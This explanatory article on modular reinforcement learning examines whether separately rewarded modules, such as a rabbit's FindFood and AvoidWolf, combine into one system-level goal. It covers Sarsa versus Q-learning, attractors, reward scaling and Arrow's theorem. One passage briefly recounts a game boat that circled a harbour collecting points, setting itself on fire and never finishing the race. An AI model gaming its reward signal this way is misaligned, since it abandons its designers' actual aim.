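# Do separately rewarded modules produce a coherent system-level goal when combined?

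## What would it mean for a system of separately rewarded parts to have a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, which is a number the designer assigns to what happened. Over many repetitions, the program shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In the textbook case, one learner has one reward, and people commonly call that reward the learner's goal.

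In many systems, designers split the job among several parts and give each part its own reward. Such a part is a *module* (also called a subagent, advisor or component). A module's reward gives a fair idea of what that module will learn to do. It is much less clear what the whole system pursues, if anything, because nobody may have written down a reward for it.

In an example from *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019), a simulated rabbit shares a five-by-five grid with one piece of food and one wolf. At each step the rabbit moves north, south, east or west. New food appears elsewhere after the rabbit eats, and the rabbit restarts in a new place if the wolf catches it. Two modules steer the rabbit. FindFood receives a reward of 1 for a meal and −0.1 for every step without one, to represent growing hunger. AvoidWolf receives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1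 for every step on which the rabbit avoids it. Splitting the task makes learning easier because each module tracks only two of the three positions, which gives 25 × 25 = 625 situations, while a single learner would have to track all three, which gives 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625.

### Reward, policy and value

The usual mathematical framework is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward and a discount factor. The learner's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what comes next. Similarly, a reward is Markovian if it depends only on the present state and action (and perhaps the next state). FindFood's reward qualifies, since a meal is worth 1 however the rabbit reached it. A reward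 for every third meal would not qualify unless the state included a count of meals. Adding memory to the state is the standard fix, but the number of states grows with the amount to be remembered.

A learner maximises its expected *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, usually a number between 0 and 1. Simpkins and Isbell set it to 0.9. If food is two moves away, FindFood's return up to the meal is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. At three moves it is −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.62. A lower γ gives later rewards less weight, so two modules with identical rewards but different discount factors can rank the same actions differently.

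The *Q-value* of an action is the return a learner expects if it takes that action now and then follows a given policy. Learners estimate Q-values from experience, and there are two common rules for doing so. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, set out the one called *Q-learning*. After each step the learner moves its old estimate part of the way towards

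r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available there. The other rule, *Sarsa*, drops the maximum and uses the Q-value of the action that the system actually takes next. For a lone learner that mostly follows its own estimates, the two rules usually come out close. For a module they can come far apart, because a module does not control its own next move.

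Suppose food lies beyond a clearing and the wolf is close by. The rabbit steps into the clearing, and FindFood receives a reward of −0.1. For FindFood, going on to the food now has a Q-value of 1 and turning back has a Q-value of only 0.2, but AvoidWolf's estimates make the rabbit turn back. Q-learning moves FindFood's estimate for entering the clearing towards −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, while Sarsa moves it towards −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.08. The higher figure is the value that entering the clearing would have if FindFood alone controlled the rabbit from then on, but AvoidWolf also influences its movements. Simpkins and Isbell give this as the reason Sarsa suits modules better.

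### Four ways of combining parts

The rabbit is a case of *shared control*: every module has a say in every action, and an *arbitrator* turns the modules' preferences into a single move. A common arbitrator adds up the Q-values and picks the action with the highest total. With some invented numbers:

| Move | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum | Sum with AvoidWolf × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −5.2 |
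| East | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| South | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 6.1 |
| West | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

The rabbit goes east, although neither module ranks east first. If AvoidWolf's designer had happened to use rewards ten times as large, the rabbit would go south.

Adding is only one way to combine modules. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes hard selection, in which one module takes over at each step, from soft selection, which takes a weighted average of several modules' preferences. The arbitrator can also learn. Simpkins and Isbell built one that receives a reward of 1 when the rabbit finds food, 0 when it meets the wolf and 0.5 on any other step, and they point out that an arbitrator's reward need not be related to the modules' rewards.

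Building agents this way can have benefits besides easier learning. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) gave an agent several internal variables to keep in balance, much as a body regulates its needs. They compared a single neural network trained by Q-learning on a combined reward with a set of Q-learners, one for each variable. The modular agent needed less exploration imposed from outside, learned from less experience and held up better under disturbances unlike those it had trained on.

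A system can also have separate modules without separate rewards. The agent in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) has four controllers (stabilise, avoid, approach and explore) that each propose a movement, and an arbiter that blends the proposals. Training adjusts the whole agent to reduce a single total loss, so it has one training objective from the start, even though it might look much like the rabbit from outside.

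In a *hierarchy*, the parts are on different levels. A high-level policy chooses a sub-policy, which then runs for some time. The most widely adopted formal version is the *option*, which consists of a sub-policy, a rule for where it may start and a rule for when it ends. Klissarov and colleagues describe how an option can have its own reward, often called a *pseudo-reward*, which is internal to the agent and distinct from the reward that the environment gives. A robot might learn to open doors this way and then use the skill whenever a plan involves a door. Reusing the skill saves a lot of work, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, and a high-level policy that can only call the skill cannot work around the failure.

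In a different arrangement, *mutual training*, one part's output serves as another part's reward. The standard example is the actor-critic method. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, analyse a single-step version. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor chooses an action and receives the critic's prediction for it as its score. The critic's score depends on how closely that prediction matches the actual reward. So the actor maximises the predicted reward, the critic minimises the prediction error, and neither maximises the reward itself.

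Finally, in a *pipeline*, parts work in sequence, and each takes the previous part's output as its input. A question-answering system might use one language model to rephrase the question, a search component to fetch documents and a second language model to write the answer. Its builders could optimise the search for relevance and the writing for readers' approval. One stage's score need not reflect what the next stage needs. Real systems often mix these arrangements. For example, an option inside a hierarchy may itself be an actor-critic pair.

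### Three senses of "the system's goal"

People who talk about a system's goal may mean what its designer wanted, what its training signals add up to, or what best predicts its behaviour. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw nearly the same distinction between ideal, design and revealed specifications. Their example is a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is the mug in its new place, on time, with nothing broken. The design specification is the formula the designer writes down, which rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The revealed specification is the one that best describes what the robot does in use, and it can differ from the other two.

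The training signal can differ from both the designer's aim and the system's eventual behaviour. Rudner and Toner describe a boat in a racing video game that learned to circle a harbour for points, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. Its behaviour fitted the training signal but not the designer's aim. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, warns that a trained agent often does not adopt its training reward as its goal, especially when the conditions of use differ from those of training.

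Separate rewards add another difficulty, because combining them into one objective requires weights that the designer may never have chosen. (Adding the rewards unchanged is also a choice of weights.) In the rabbit example, the two module rewards sum to 1.1 on a step with a meal, 0 on an uneventful step and −1.1 on a step that ends with the wolf. Dividing these sums by 2.2 and adding 0.5 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which happens to be the reward that Simpkins and Isbell gave their arbitrator. In a world that never ends, such rescaling and shifting leaves the best policy unchanged, so the two candidates for the system's goal, the summed rewards and the arbitrator's reward, agree. They no longer agree if AvoidWolf's rewards are multiplied by ten. The sums become 2, 0.9 and −10.1, and compared with an uneventful step, the wolf now lowers the reward by ten times as much as a meal raises it.

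The remaining option is to treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals when doing so helps to explain or predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) applies it to AI, using words like "belief" and "goal" if and only if they describe a system usefully, and leaving open whether the system has mental states. This approach suits modular systems well because a goal in this sense need not be located in any one part.

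A system's goal also has to predict its behaviour outside the circumstances in which it normally runs. Levine uses the example of a thermostat. In an ordinary house, the goal of keeping the room at the set temperature predicts the thermostat's behaviour perfectly. But if someone wires its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, each drop in temperature makes it call for more cooling, so the room gets even colder. The thermostat keeps the room at the set temperature only while the machinery around it stays the same. From here on, *system-level goal* means an objective that predicts what the whole system does, including in situations that someone has deliberately changed. Behaviour is *coherent* if one consistent set of preferences can account for it.

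### Goals that fit anything

Requiring a goal to predict behaviour is a demanding standard only if the goal can fail it, and some goals cannot. If a system values every outcome equally, anything it does is optimal, so this "goal" is compatible with any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such a description makes no false predictions, only vacuous ones. They count an agent as non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. A goal chosen after the fact to match the behaviour is no better. One can always say that the rabbit aimed to make exactly the moves it made, but this doesn't help predict its next move.

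*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness, the degree to which a goal predicts a system's behaviour, is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. For example, if a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one searching as well as it can. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns, random movement again looks like optimal pursuit. It is also unclear whether the mouse's goal is this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger.

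To say that a system has a goal is to say that a model of it as pursuing that goal fits. Some models fit far better than others, and formal measures of goal-directedness try to quantify the difference. But we can't expect to identify a single true goal this way. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that there are usually many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. Levine adds that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a picture of the world. If a delivery drone sets a pizza down on a highway, it may have a bad goal, or it may have a good goal and a map that marks the highway as the customer's address.

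We can also explain a modular system's behavior by describing its parts instead of attributing a goal to it. A complete description of the modules and the arbitrator will always predict the behavior at least as well as any goal. Attributing a goal is useful if the goal is far shorter to describe and still predicts the behavior correctly when the situation changes.

### Four possible outcomes

A system of separately rewarded parts may pursue the sum of the local rewards, as the rabbit seems to when it goes east, trading some food for some safety. Adding Q-values does not guarantee this. In the clearing, a FindFood module trained by Q-learning would add to the total an estimate of 0.8 for a future that would not happen.

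Alternatively, one module's reward can dominate. In the last column of the table, the rabbit goes south because AvoidWolf's numbers are bigger. FindFood is still learning and contributing to the total, but wherever the modules disagree, AvoidWolf's reward is almost enough on its own to predict the move.

The whole system may also pursue a goal that no module is rewarded for. The clearest case is the actor-critic pair. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that the two parts together act to maximise the actual reward, which makes them a *collective agent*, a group whose joint behaviour one can predict by treating it as a single rational agent. In this case the new goal is the one the designer wanted, but being a collective agent doesn't guarantee that.

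It is also possible that no single goal fits the system's behavior. Imagine a rabbit whose arbitrator gives control to a FindFood module on even steps and an AvoidWolf module on odd ones. If the wolf is sitting next to the food, the rabbit keeps stepping forward and back while it gets hungrier. No ranking of outcomes by food and safety explains both moves. We could say that the rabbit wants to be near food at even times and far from the wolf at odd times, but that only restates the arbitrator's schedule, so it is better to describe the rabbit in terms of its separate modules.

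Ordinary observation often can't distinguish these outcomes. If the food lies to the north and the wolf to the south, both modules favour going north, and so do their sum, the tenfold-scaled sum and the arbitrator that works by the clock. The predictions differ only where the modules disagree, so a designer who wants to know which outcome has occurred may have to create such a disagreement deliberately.

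## When do modules that share control of every action add up to one goal?

The rabbit's arbitrator picks the action with the highest total Q-value. Russell and Zimdars (2003) called this design *Q-decomposition* in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Simpkins and Isbell point out that when the modules learn by Sarsa, the method is equivalent to *greatest-mass Sarsa*.

Russell and Zimdars consider it an advantage that modules supply Q-values and not just recommendations. The rabbit's best compromise was to go east, which neither module ranked first, so an arbitrator that received only each module's top-ranked move could not have found it.

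Russell and Zimdars showed that a system whose modules share control of every action maximises the sum of the modules' rewards if they learn by Sarsa, but generally does not if they learn by Q-learning, even with the same rewards and the same arbitrator.

### Why Sarsa modules add up

Suppose that the whole system follows some fixed policy. The total reward at each step is the sum of the modules' rewards, so the total expected return is the sum of the modules' expected returns:

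Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues prove that this also holds for weighted sums of the modules' rewards, however complicated each reward is.

The equation holds only if every Q-value in it refers to the same policy. Sarsa modules satisfy this because each one updates towards the value of the action that the system actually takes next. If that action is a′, the modules' targets add up to

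Σ [rⱼ + γQⱼ(s′, a′)] = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the summed reward and Q the summed Q-value. The right-hand side is exactly the target of a single Sarsa learner whose reward is r. The arbitrator also chooses by Q. So if the modules share a learning rate, they go through the same steps as that single learner and arrive at the same policy. In this case the system-level goal is the summed reward, and it doesn't matter that no module was trained on it.

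The argument holds only if the module rewards add up to the reward that one cares about. (If the reward scales are unequal, the system still maximises a sum, but a different one.) The modules must also share a discount factor, since otherwise γ can't be factored out of the sum. And each module must see the full state, because the next action depends on everything that any module responds to.

The last condition is awkward because Q-decomposition can speed up learning by letting each module observe only part of the state, as *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recounts. FindFood, for example, receives no information about the wolf. If the wolf is nearby half the time when the rabbit enters the clearing, FindFood's Sarsa estimate for that step will settle around 0.44, halfway between the 0.8 for going on to the food and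 the 0.08 for turning back. That estimate is too low when the wolf is far away and too high when it is near.

Russell and Zimdars say that a much reduced state is enough in some cases. FindFood could safely ignore the wolf if the wolf didn't affect the rabbit's route, but AvoidWolf's purpose is to change that route.

Exploration causes a smaller problem. Sarsa learns the value of what the system does, including any random moves it makes to explore. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues note in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* that designers usually switch these moves off after training, but the learned values still include their effects. For example, a path along a cliff edge will look worse than it is if its value includes the occasional random step over the edge.

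### The error in Q-learning modules

A Q-learning module updates towards the value of its own best next action, whatever the arbitrator would choose. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when an arbitrator adds up the results. The summed target is

r + γ Σⱼ max Qⱼ(s′, a′)

whereas a single Q-learner with the summed reward would use

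r + γ max Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′)

The sum of the modules' maximum values has replaced the maximum of their summed values. The sum of maxima can never be smaller, because each module can choose a different action when its maximum is taken, while the system can take only one. In the rabbit's table, FindFood's best value is 0.8 and AvoidWolf's is 0.6, so the sum of maxima is 1.4. The best single move, east, has a total of only 0.9. The difference of 0.5 arises only because the two modules rank different moves first.

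The error inflates the values of states where the modules disagree, so it attracts the system to those states and can keep it there. Inflating every value equally would do no harm, because the ranking of actions would stay the same.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two goals and three actions. It can go to goal 1 for a reward of r₁, go to goal 2 for a reward of r₂, or stay where it is for nothing. Reaching either goal ends the episode. Each module values staying at γ times its own reward, on the assumption that the system will go to that module's goal on the next step. The totals are:

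| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Sum | Sum with r₁ = r₂ = 1, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | r₁ | 0 | r₁ | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | r₂ | r₂ | 1 |
| Stay | γr₁ | γr₂ | γ(r₁ + r₂) | 1.8 |

So the system stays. The state and the totals are the same at every later step, so it never moves, and its actual return is zero. The correct value of waiting one step is 0.9, because the system can reach only one of the goals afterwards. A system that maximised the summed reward would therefore go to one of them immediately.

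Laroche and colleagues note that this resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it is equally hungry and thirsty and can't decide whether to eat or drink, but they point out that the problem doesn't depend on the goals being equally good. Suppose that r₁ is 3 and r₂ is 1. Staying is then worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and going to the better goal is worth 3, so the system still stays. Breaking ties at random would not help, because there is no tie. With γ at 0.9, the system moves only if one reward is at least about nine times the other.

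Besides earning too little, the system is incoherent in a stricter sense, because no ranking of the three outcomes (goal 1, goal 2 or nothing) can produce all of its choices. If the way to goal 2 is blocked, module 2's values fall to zero and the system goes straight to goal 1. If goal 1 is blocked instead, it goes to goal 2. It therefore chooses either goal over nothing when only one is available, but chooses nothing when both are.

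### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues call a state an *attractor* if

max Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, a) < γ Σⱼ max Qⱼ(s, a)

where both maxima run over the actions available in s, and the Q-values include any weights that the arbitrator gives the modules. The left side is the highest total that any action offers now. The right side is what the modules' values would add up to if the system did nothing for one step and each module then got its own way. They prove that a state satisfies this inequality if and only if a system of Q-learning modules would choose to stay there, given the option.

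A system can get stuck while still moving. If the single starting state in the example is replaced by a group of similar states, with an action that moves randomly among them, the system will wander within the group forever and never reach either goal. But if no action keeps the system in the attractor, it will leave despite the inequality.

Attractors also appear in ordinary navigation. In another example, an agent stands with a wall to its south and three equally distant fruits to its north, east and west. Each fruit has its own module. A fruit is worth γ to its module if the agent moves towards it, γ² if the agent wastes a move, and γ³ if the agent moves away from it. Moving towards any one fruit means moving away from the other two, for a total of γ + 2γ³. Walking into the wall leaves all the distances unchanged, for a total of 3γ². The agent therefore prefers the wall when

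3γ² > γ + 2γ³

Dividing by γ and rearranging gives (2γ − 1)(γ − 1) < 0, which is true for any γ between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 2.43 for the wall and about 2.36 for a fruit. The difference is the same at every step, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

Lowering the discount factor removes the problem. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state cannot be an attractor if γ is at most 1/(number of actions − 1), when moves have predictable results, every move can be undone and no reward is negative. With four actions, the limit is 1/3. This limit is exact for an agent surrounded by four equal goals, because adding a fourth fruit to the earlier calculation gives an attractor whenever γ is above 1/3. But that agent has no wall to walk into, and they argue that the limit for not getting stuck can be relaxed to 1/(number of actions − 2). With four actions, this is 1/2, which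 matches the three-fruit case.

This remedy removes attractors, but the resulting system gives almost no weight to rewards a few moves away. With γ at 1/3, five steps of discounting reduce a reward of 1 to about 0.004. The remedy therefore doesn't suit a designer who wants a far-sighted system.

Some tasks also can't produce attractors, whatever the discount factor. Laroche and colleagues call a module *progressive* if no action is ever worse for it than losing a turn, and they prove that a system made up only of progressive modules has no attractors. Scheduling can meet this condition, with each module responsible for advancing one job. Navigation doesn't, because a step towards one place is often a step away from another. A system without attractors will keep making progress, but it may do so in a poor order and so fail to maximise the summed reward.

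### What each module assumes about the next action

The learning rules differ in which next action a module uses to calculate its values. Laroche and colleagues compare three planning methods. *Egocentric* planning uses the action with the highest value for that module, as if the module controlled every later action. *Agnostic* planning treats all future actions as equally likely. *Empathic* planning uses the action that the combined system would choose. Q-learning modules are egocentric. Sarsa is close to empathic, but it uses the action that the system actually takes, including exploratory ones.

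| Method | Next action used in the update | What the summed values describe, given the full state |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | The module's own best action | No single policy |
| Agnostic | All actions, equally weighted | A policy of moving at random |
| Sarsa | The action the system takes | The current policy, exploration included |
| Empathic | The action with the highest sum | The best policy for the summed reward |

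Agnostic modules have no attractors because they all evaluate the same policy, moving at random, so their values add up correctly. But the system doesn't actually move at random, so these values can mislead it. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge where two of the four moves lead over the edge. A random walker has a one in eight chance of surviving three moves, so an agnostic system will avoid the bridge, even though it could walk straight across. Choosing the best action by these values is only guaranteed to beat moving at random.

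Empathic modules update towards the value of the action that the arbitrator currently ranks highest. If they see the full state, their targets add up to

r + γQ(s′, best a′) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the target of a single Q-learner with the summed reward. The maximum is back outside the sum, so Laroche and colleagues can prove that the system reaches the best policy for that reward. If each module sees only part of the state, it has to guess what the arbitrator will choose, and the proof no longer works.

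Juozapaitis and colleagues use the same update and also prove that, for learners that store their values in a table, each module's Q-values converge to that module's correct share of the total under the best policy. The separate values can therefore help explain a decision. If the system prefers one move to another, the difference in each module's value between the two moves indicates how much food, safety or fuel contributed to the preference.

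They also tested what happens when the shares are wrong. In a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, agents with the empathic and Sarsa updates learned the best route to the larger treasure. An agent with egocentric updates reached the cell directly below the treasure, then kept walking into the wall on its right until the episode ended. Moving up to the treasure would have ended the episode, while walking into the wall seemed to keep both the treasure and some gold back among the cliffs within reach, because one module's values were based on moving to the treasure and another's on going to the gold. This is the same two-goal attractor, in an agent that learned its values from experience. In a simulated lunar landing, the egocentric agent's policy kept getting worse during training, while the other two agents learned to land safely.

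MacGlashan and colleagues found the opposite error when they split the value estimates in soft actor-critic by reward component. Soft actor-critic is a common reinforcement learning method that keeps two estimates of each value and uses the lower one to guard against overestimation. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component makes the total too low. For example, if one network estimates two components at 3 and 1 and the other estimates them at 1 and 3, both totals are 4, but the sum of the minima is 2. They corrected this by using all the estimates from whichever network had the lower total. Across eight environments, a naive version of the split performed significantly worse than ordinary soft actor-critic. With this correction and a method for handling conflicts between the components during training, the split version did slightly better than the original.

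### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues compared their planning methods on Pac-Boy, a simplified maze game. The player moves among 76 positions while two ghosts move at random. Each of the 75 positions where the player doesn't start has a 50% chance of containing a fruit. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gives a reward of −10. The game ends when the player has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps. The game has about 10²⁸ possible states, far too many to list in a table.

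Each possible fruit location had its own module, which received only the player's position and whether its fruit was still there. Each ghost also had a module, which received the positions of the player and that ghost. On average, 39.5 modules were active at the start of a game. Training lasted 50 rounds of 20,000 steps each, with 80 test games after each round. The expected maximum score was 37.5, and a player moving at random averaged about −80.

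With γ at 0.9, the egocentric system behaved as predicted. The player went to the centre of the maze and stopped there, moving only when a ghost came close. It scored barely better than a simple Q-learner with a linear model. With γ at 0.4, the egocentric system was nearly optimal. The empathic system with γ at 0.9 was also nearly optimal, though it had some difficulty with the last fruits and needed about 20 more turns to finish a game. The agnostic system did less well and rarely ate all the fruit, but still came closer to the maximum than a standard deep Q-network trained on the whole game.

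The good result at a discount factor of 0.4 is partly due to the game. Short-sightedness does little harm in Pac-Boy because always going to the nearest fruit is close to the best plan. The value 0.4 is above the guaranteed limit of 1/3, though below the relaxed limit of 1/2, and the ghost penalties violate the theorem's assumption about negative rewards anyway. The weakness of heavy discounting showed when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards. Five steps of discounting at 0.4 reduce a fruit's value to about 0.01, which noise can easily obscure, while at 0.9 the value is still 0.59. The empathic system outperformed the egocentric one even when the empathic system's noise had a hundred times the variance.

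The empathic modules observed only part of the state, so the optimality proof did not cover them. Laroche and colleagues still report that they never saw the method fail to converge, and that it learned a nearly optimal policy within ten rounds. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple game. A fruit module in that game does not observe the other fruits or the ghosts, though it still observes what is most relevant to it.

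### Ms. Pac-Man and the price of easier learning

People add up separately learned values, despite the errors this can cause, largely because the correct values can be very hard to learn. Laroche and colleagues demonstrated this on a five-by-five grid with five fruits. Given perfect values, an agent that followed the optimal return collected the fruit much faster than one that followed the egocentric sum. But when they trained neural networks to reproduce each kind of value from only 1,000 examples, the network that learned the egocentric sum did better, because its target was a much simpler function. Its performance still dropped sharply as γ approached 1.

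*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known success of this approach, on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which was then among the hardest in a standard set of test games. The system gave each pellet, fruit and ghost its own value function and added up the results. The full game has around 10⁷⁷ states, but each of the nearly 1,800 value functions had to cover only about a thousand.

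| | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human player | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier published result | 6,673 | 2,251 |

The designers helped the system by extracting the position of every object from the screen and specifying which object gave which reward. The object positions alone don't explain the scores, though. When van Seijen and colleagues gave similar information to A3C, an established learning algorithm, it scored only 2,423 and 589. They also report a score of 999,990, the highest the game can display, but that version memorised sequences of moves that had cleared a level and replayed them. This works only if the game always starts the same way.

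None of these scores implies that the system maximised the game's reward. Van Seijen and colleagues call a training target *consistent* if choosing the best action by it gives an optimal policy, and they state that the sum of egocentric values is "generally not consistent". In Ms. Pac-Man they instead used the agnostic method, which uses values for a player that moves randomly. They had found that this method often gives good policies in navigation tasks, but they don't claim that these policies are optimal.

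Van Seijen and colleagues' attempts to improve the system also raise doubts about what it was pursuing. An early version reached about 10,000 points and then got worse with further training. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost values outweighed the pellet values, so Ms. Pac-Man avoided the ghosts and failed to finish the level. This became worse as the system learned about ghosts more accurately. They solved the problem by rescaling the combined value of everything that earns points to lie between 0 and 1, then adding the ghost values with a smaller weight.

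The rescaling helps the system finish levels, but it also changes the exchange rate between points and danger as the board empties. That need not rule out a single goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that having several drives is compatible with a single reward, and that weights which depend on context can be absorbed into the state. But this works for weights applied to each reward as it arrives, whereas the Ms. Pac-Man system rescales its estimate of the entire future at every step, so the same future pellet can count for little now and for a lot ten moves later. "Maximise the score while avoiding ghosts" is a fair summary of its behaviour, but the system doesn't provably maximise that objective.

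The size of a module's values can also be a poor guide to its effect on the system's actions. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a reward component's *influence* by how much the chosen action would change if that component were removed. A component that adds a large but nearly equal amount to every action's total has almost no influence. In a simulated walking robot, the reward for moving forward dominated most decisions. In one test run, the penalty for falling dominated instead when the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, and later when it met an obstacle that it couldn't pass.

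### How much does a partial view cost?

Recent work has made some progress on the condition that practical systems most often violate, which is that every module should see the full state. The sharpest result is from Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*. They study a related problem in which each agent has its own state and its own action, and the total reward is the sum of the agents' local rewards. For a given policy, they ask when the value of the whole can be written exactly as

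V(s₁, s₂) = V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂)

so that each part of the value depends on one agent's state alone.

An exact split is clearly possible if the agents are independent. Chen and Peng show that it's also possible for some agents that interact, as long as the rule for how the joint state changes can be written as a weighted combination of rules for independent agents. Suppose a shared coin toss decides at each step whether both agents move quickly or both move slowly. Their movements are correlated, but the values still add up, because each agent's prospects depend only on its own state and the coin. If no such combination exists, Chen and Peng call the system *entangled*, by analogy with quantum physics, and prove that the split can't be exact for every choice of local rewards. Drivers on a ride-hailing platform affect each other in a more troublesome way, because once one driver accepts an order,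 the others can't.

Systems can be more or less entangled, and the error in the summed value is at most proportional to the distance between the system and the nearest one that isn't entangled. For a widely used family of policies that rank agents by a score, the error grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents. With a hundred times as many agents, the bound on the total error is only ten times as large, so the bound per agent shrinks. This helps explain why ride-hailing companies have done well by adding up values learned individually for each driver.

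Chen and Peng's theorems don't apply directly to the rabbit. It has two modules rather than thousands, and they share a single action that depends on both the food and the wolf. The theorems also concern the evaluation of a given policy, not whether a system that acts on the sums will find the best policy.

Other work confirms that a local view is safe when actions have local effects. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) describes an exact split of the Q-function for cases where each component of an action affects its own separate part of the state and the reward. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents in a network whose influence spreads by at most one link per step. An agent can ignore any reward that its actions have not had time to reach, and improving its local value changes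 its policy in the same direction as improving the total would. Under shared control there is often no such reward to ignore, since each step the rabbit takes affects its distance from both the food and the wolf.

Training the local values together does not guarantee a good result either. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines methods that fit a combination of local values to a shared reward. In some of them, the joint action that currently looks best determines how heavily each training example is weighted, and the training then determines which joint action looks best next. This loop can get stuck on a suboptimal action. The result resembles an attractor, but it comes from the learning process, whereas the two-goal system is stuck even after its modules have learned their values perfectly.

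A related result concerns models that answer questions about images. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) analyses a training method that generates a group of G answers and scores each one relative to the rest of the group. With two rewards, the loss from handling them separately instead of jointly is at most

(w₁w₂ |Cov(R₁, R₂)| + σ²) / G

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the rewards, Cov(R₁, R₂) is their covariance (a measure of how far they vary together), and σ² reflects the effect of normalising each reward's scores separately. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the first term disappears. The bound ignores the sign of the covariance, so two rewards that rise and fall together loosen it as much as two that conflict. It limits how large the loss can be without identifying which systems suffer it. In the sum of maxima, by contrast, rewards whose modules rank the same action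 first cause no error at all.

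## What happens when modules conflict or use different reward scales?

A system of Sarsa modules maximises the sum of their rewards, whatever their scales, so the scales help determine what the system pursues. This becomes a practical problem when different people write the modules. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) gives an example in which the rabbit, the wolf and the food are in a row, in that order. The rabbit can step right, into the wolf, or left, away from it. FindFood has its usual rewards, and AvoidWolf receives 0.5 for a safe step.

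| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| AvoidWolf | −0.4 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.57 |
| Sum with FindFood × 10 | 7.6 | 7.15 |

(Simpkins gives 0.72 instead of 0.62, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the outcome.) With the original rewards, the rabbit steps left. If FindFood's rewards are ten times as large, the rabbit steps right and the wolf eats it.

Multiplying all of FindFood's rewards by ten leaves its ranking of actions the same in every situation, so a programmer who tested it alone would notice no difference between the two versions. The difference appears only when FindFood shares control with another module.

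### Why no arbitrator meets every reasonable condition

Perhaps a better arbitrator could ignore the scales. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that this always has a price. They treated the modules as voters and the agent's action as the result of an election, then applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. Simpkins and Isbell list five conditions that an ideal arbitrator would meet:

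- *Universality*: it works with any set of modules, whatever their Q-values.
- *Unanimity*: if every module ranks north above east, so does the arbitrator.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: its choice between north and east depends only on the modules' values for those two moves, and not on whether south is available.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all of one module's Q-values by the same positive number makes no difference.
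- *Non-dictatorship*: no module gets its way every time.

If there are three or more actions, no arbitrator can meet all five. The proof first shows that scale invariance and independence together remove all information about how strong a preference is. Scale invariance here also covers adding a constant to all of a module's values, which doesn't change its ranking either. Suppose FindFood values north at 0.8 and east at 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.3 turns these values into 1 and 0. Similar arithmetic does the same to any pair of values where north is higher, so the arbitrator can only use the order in which each module ranks the two moves.

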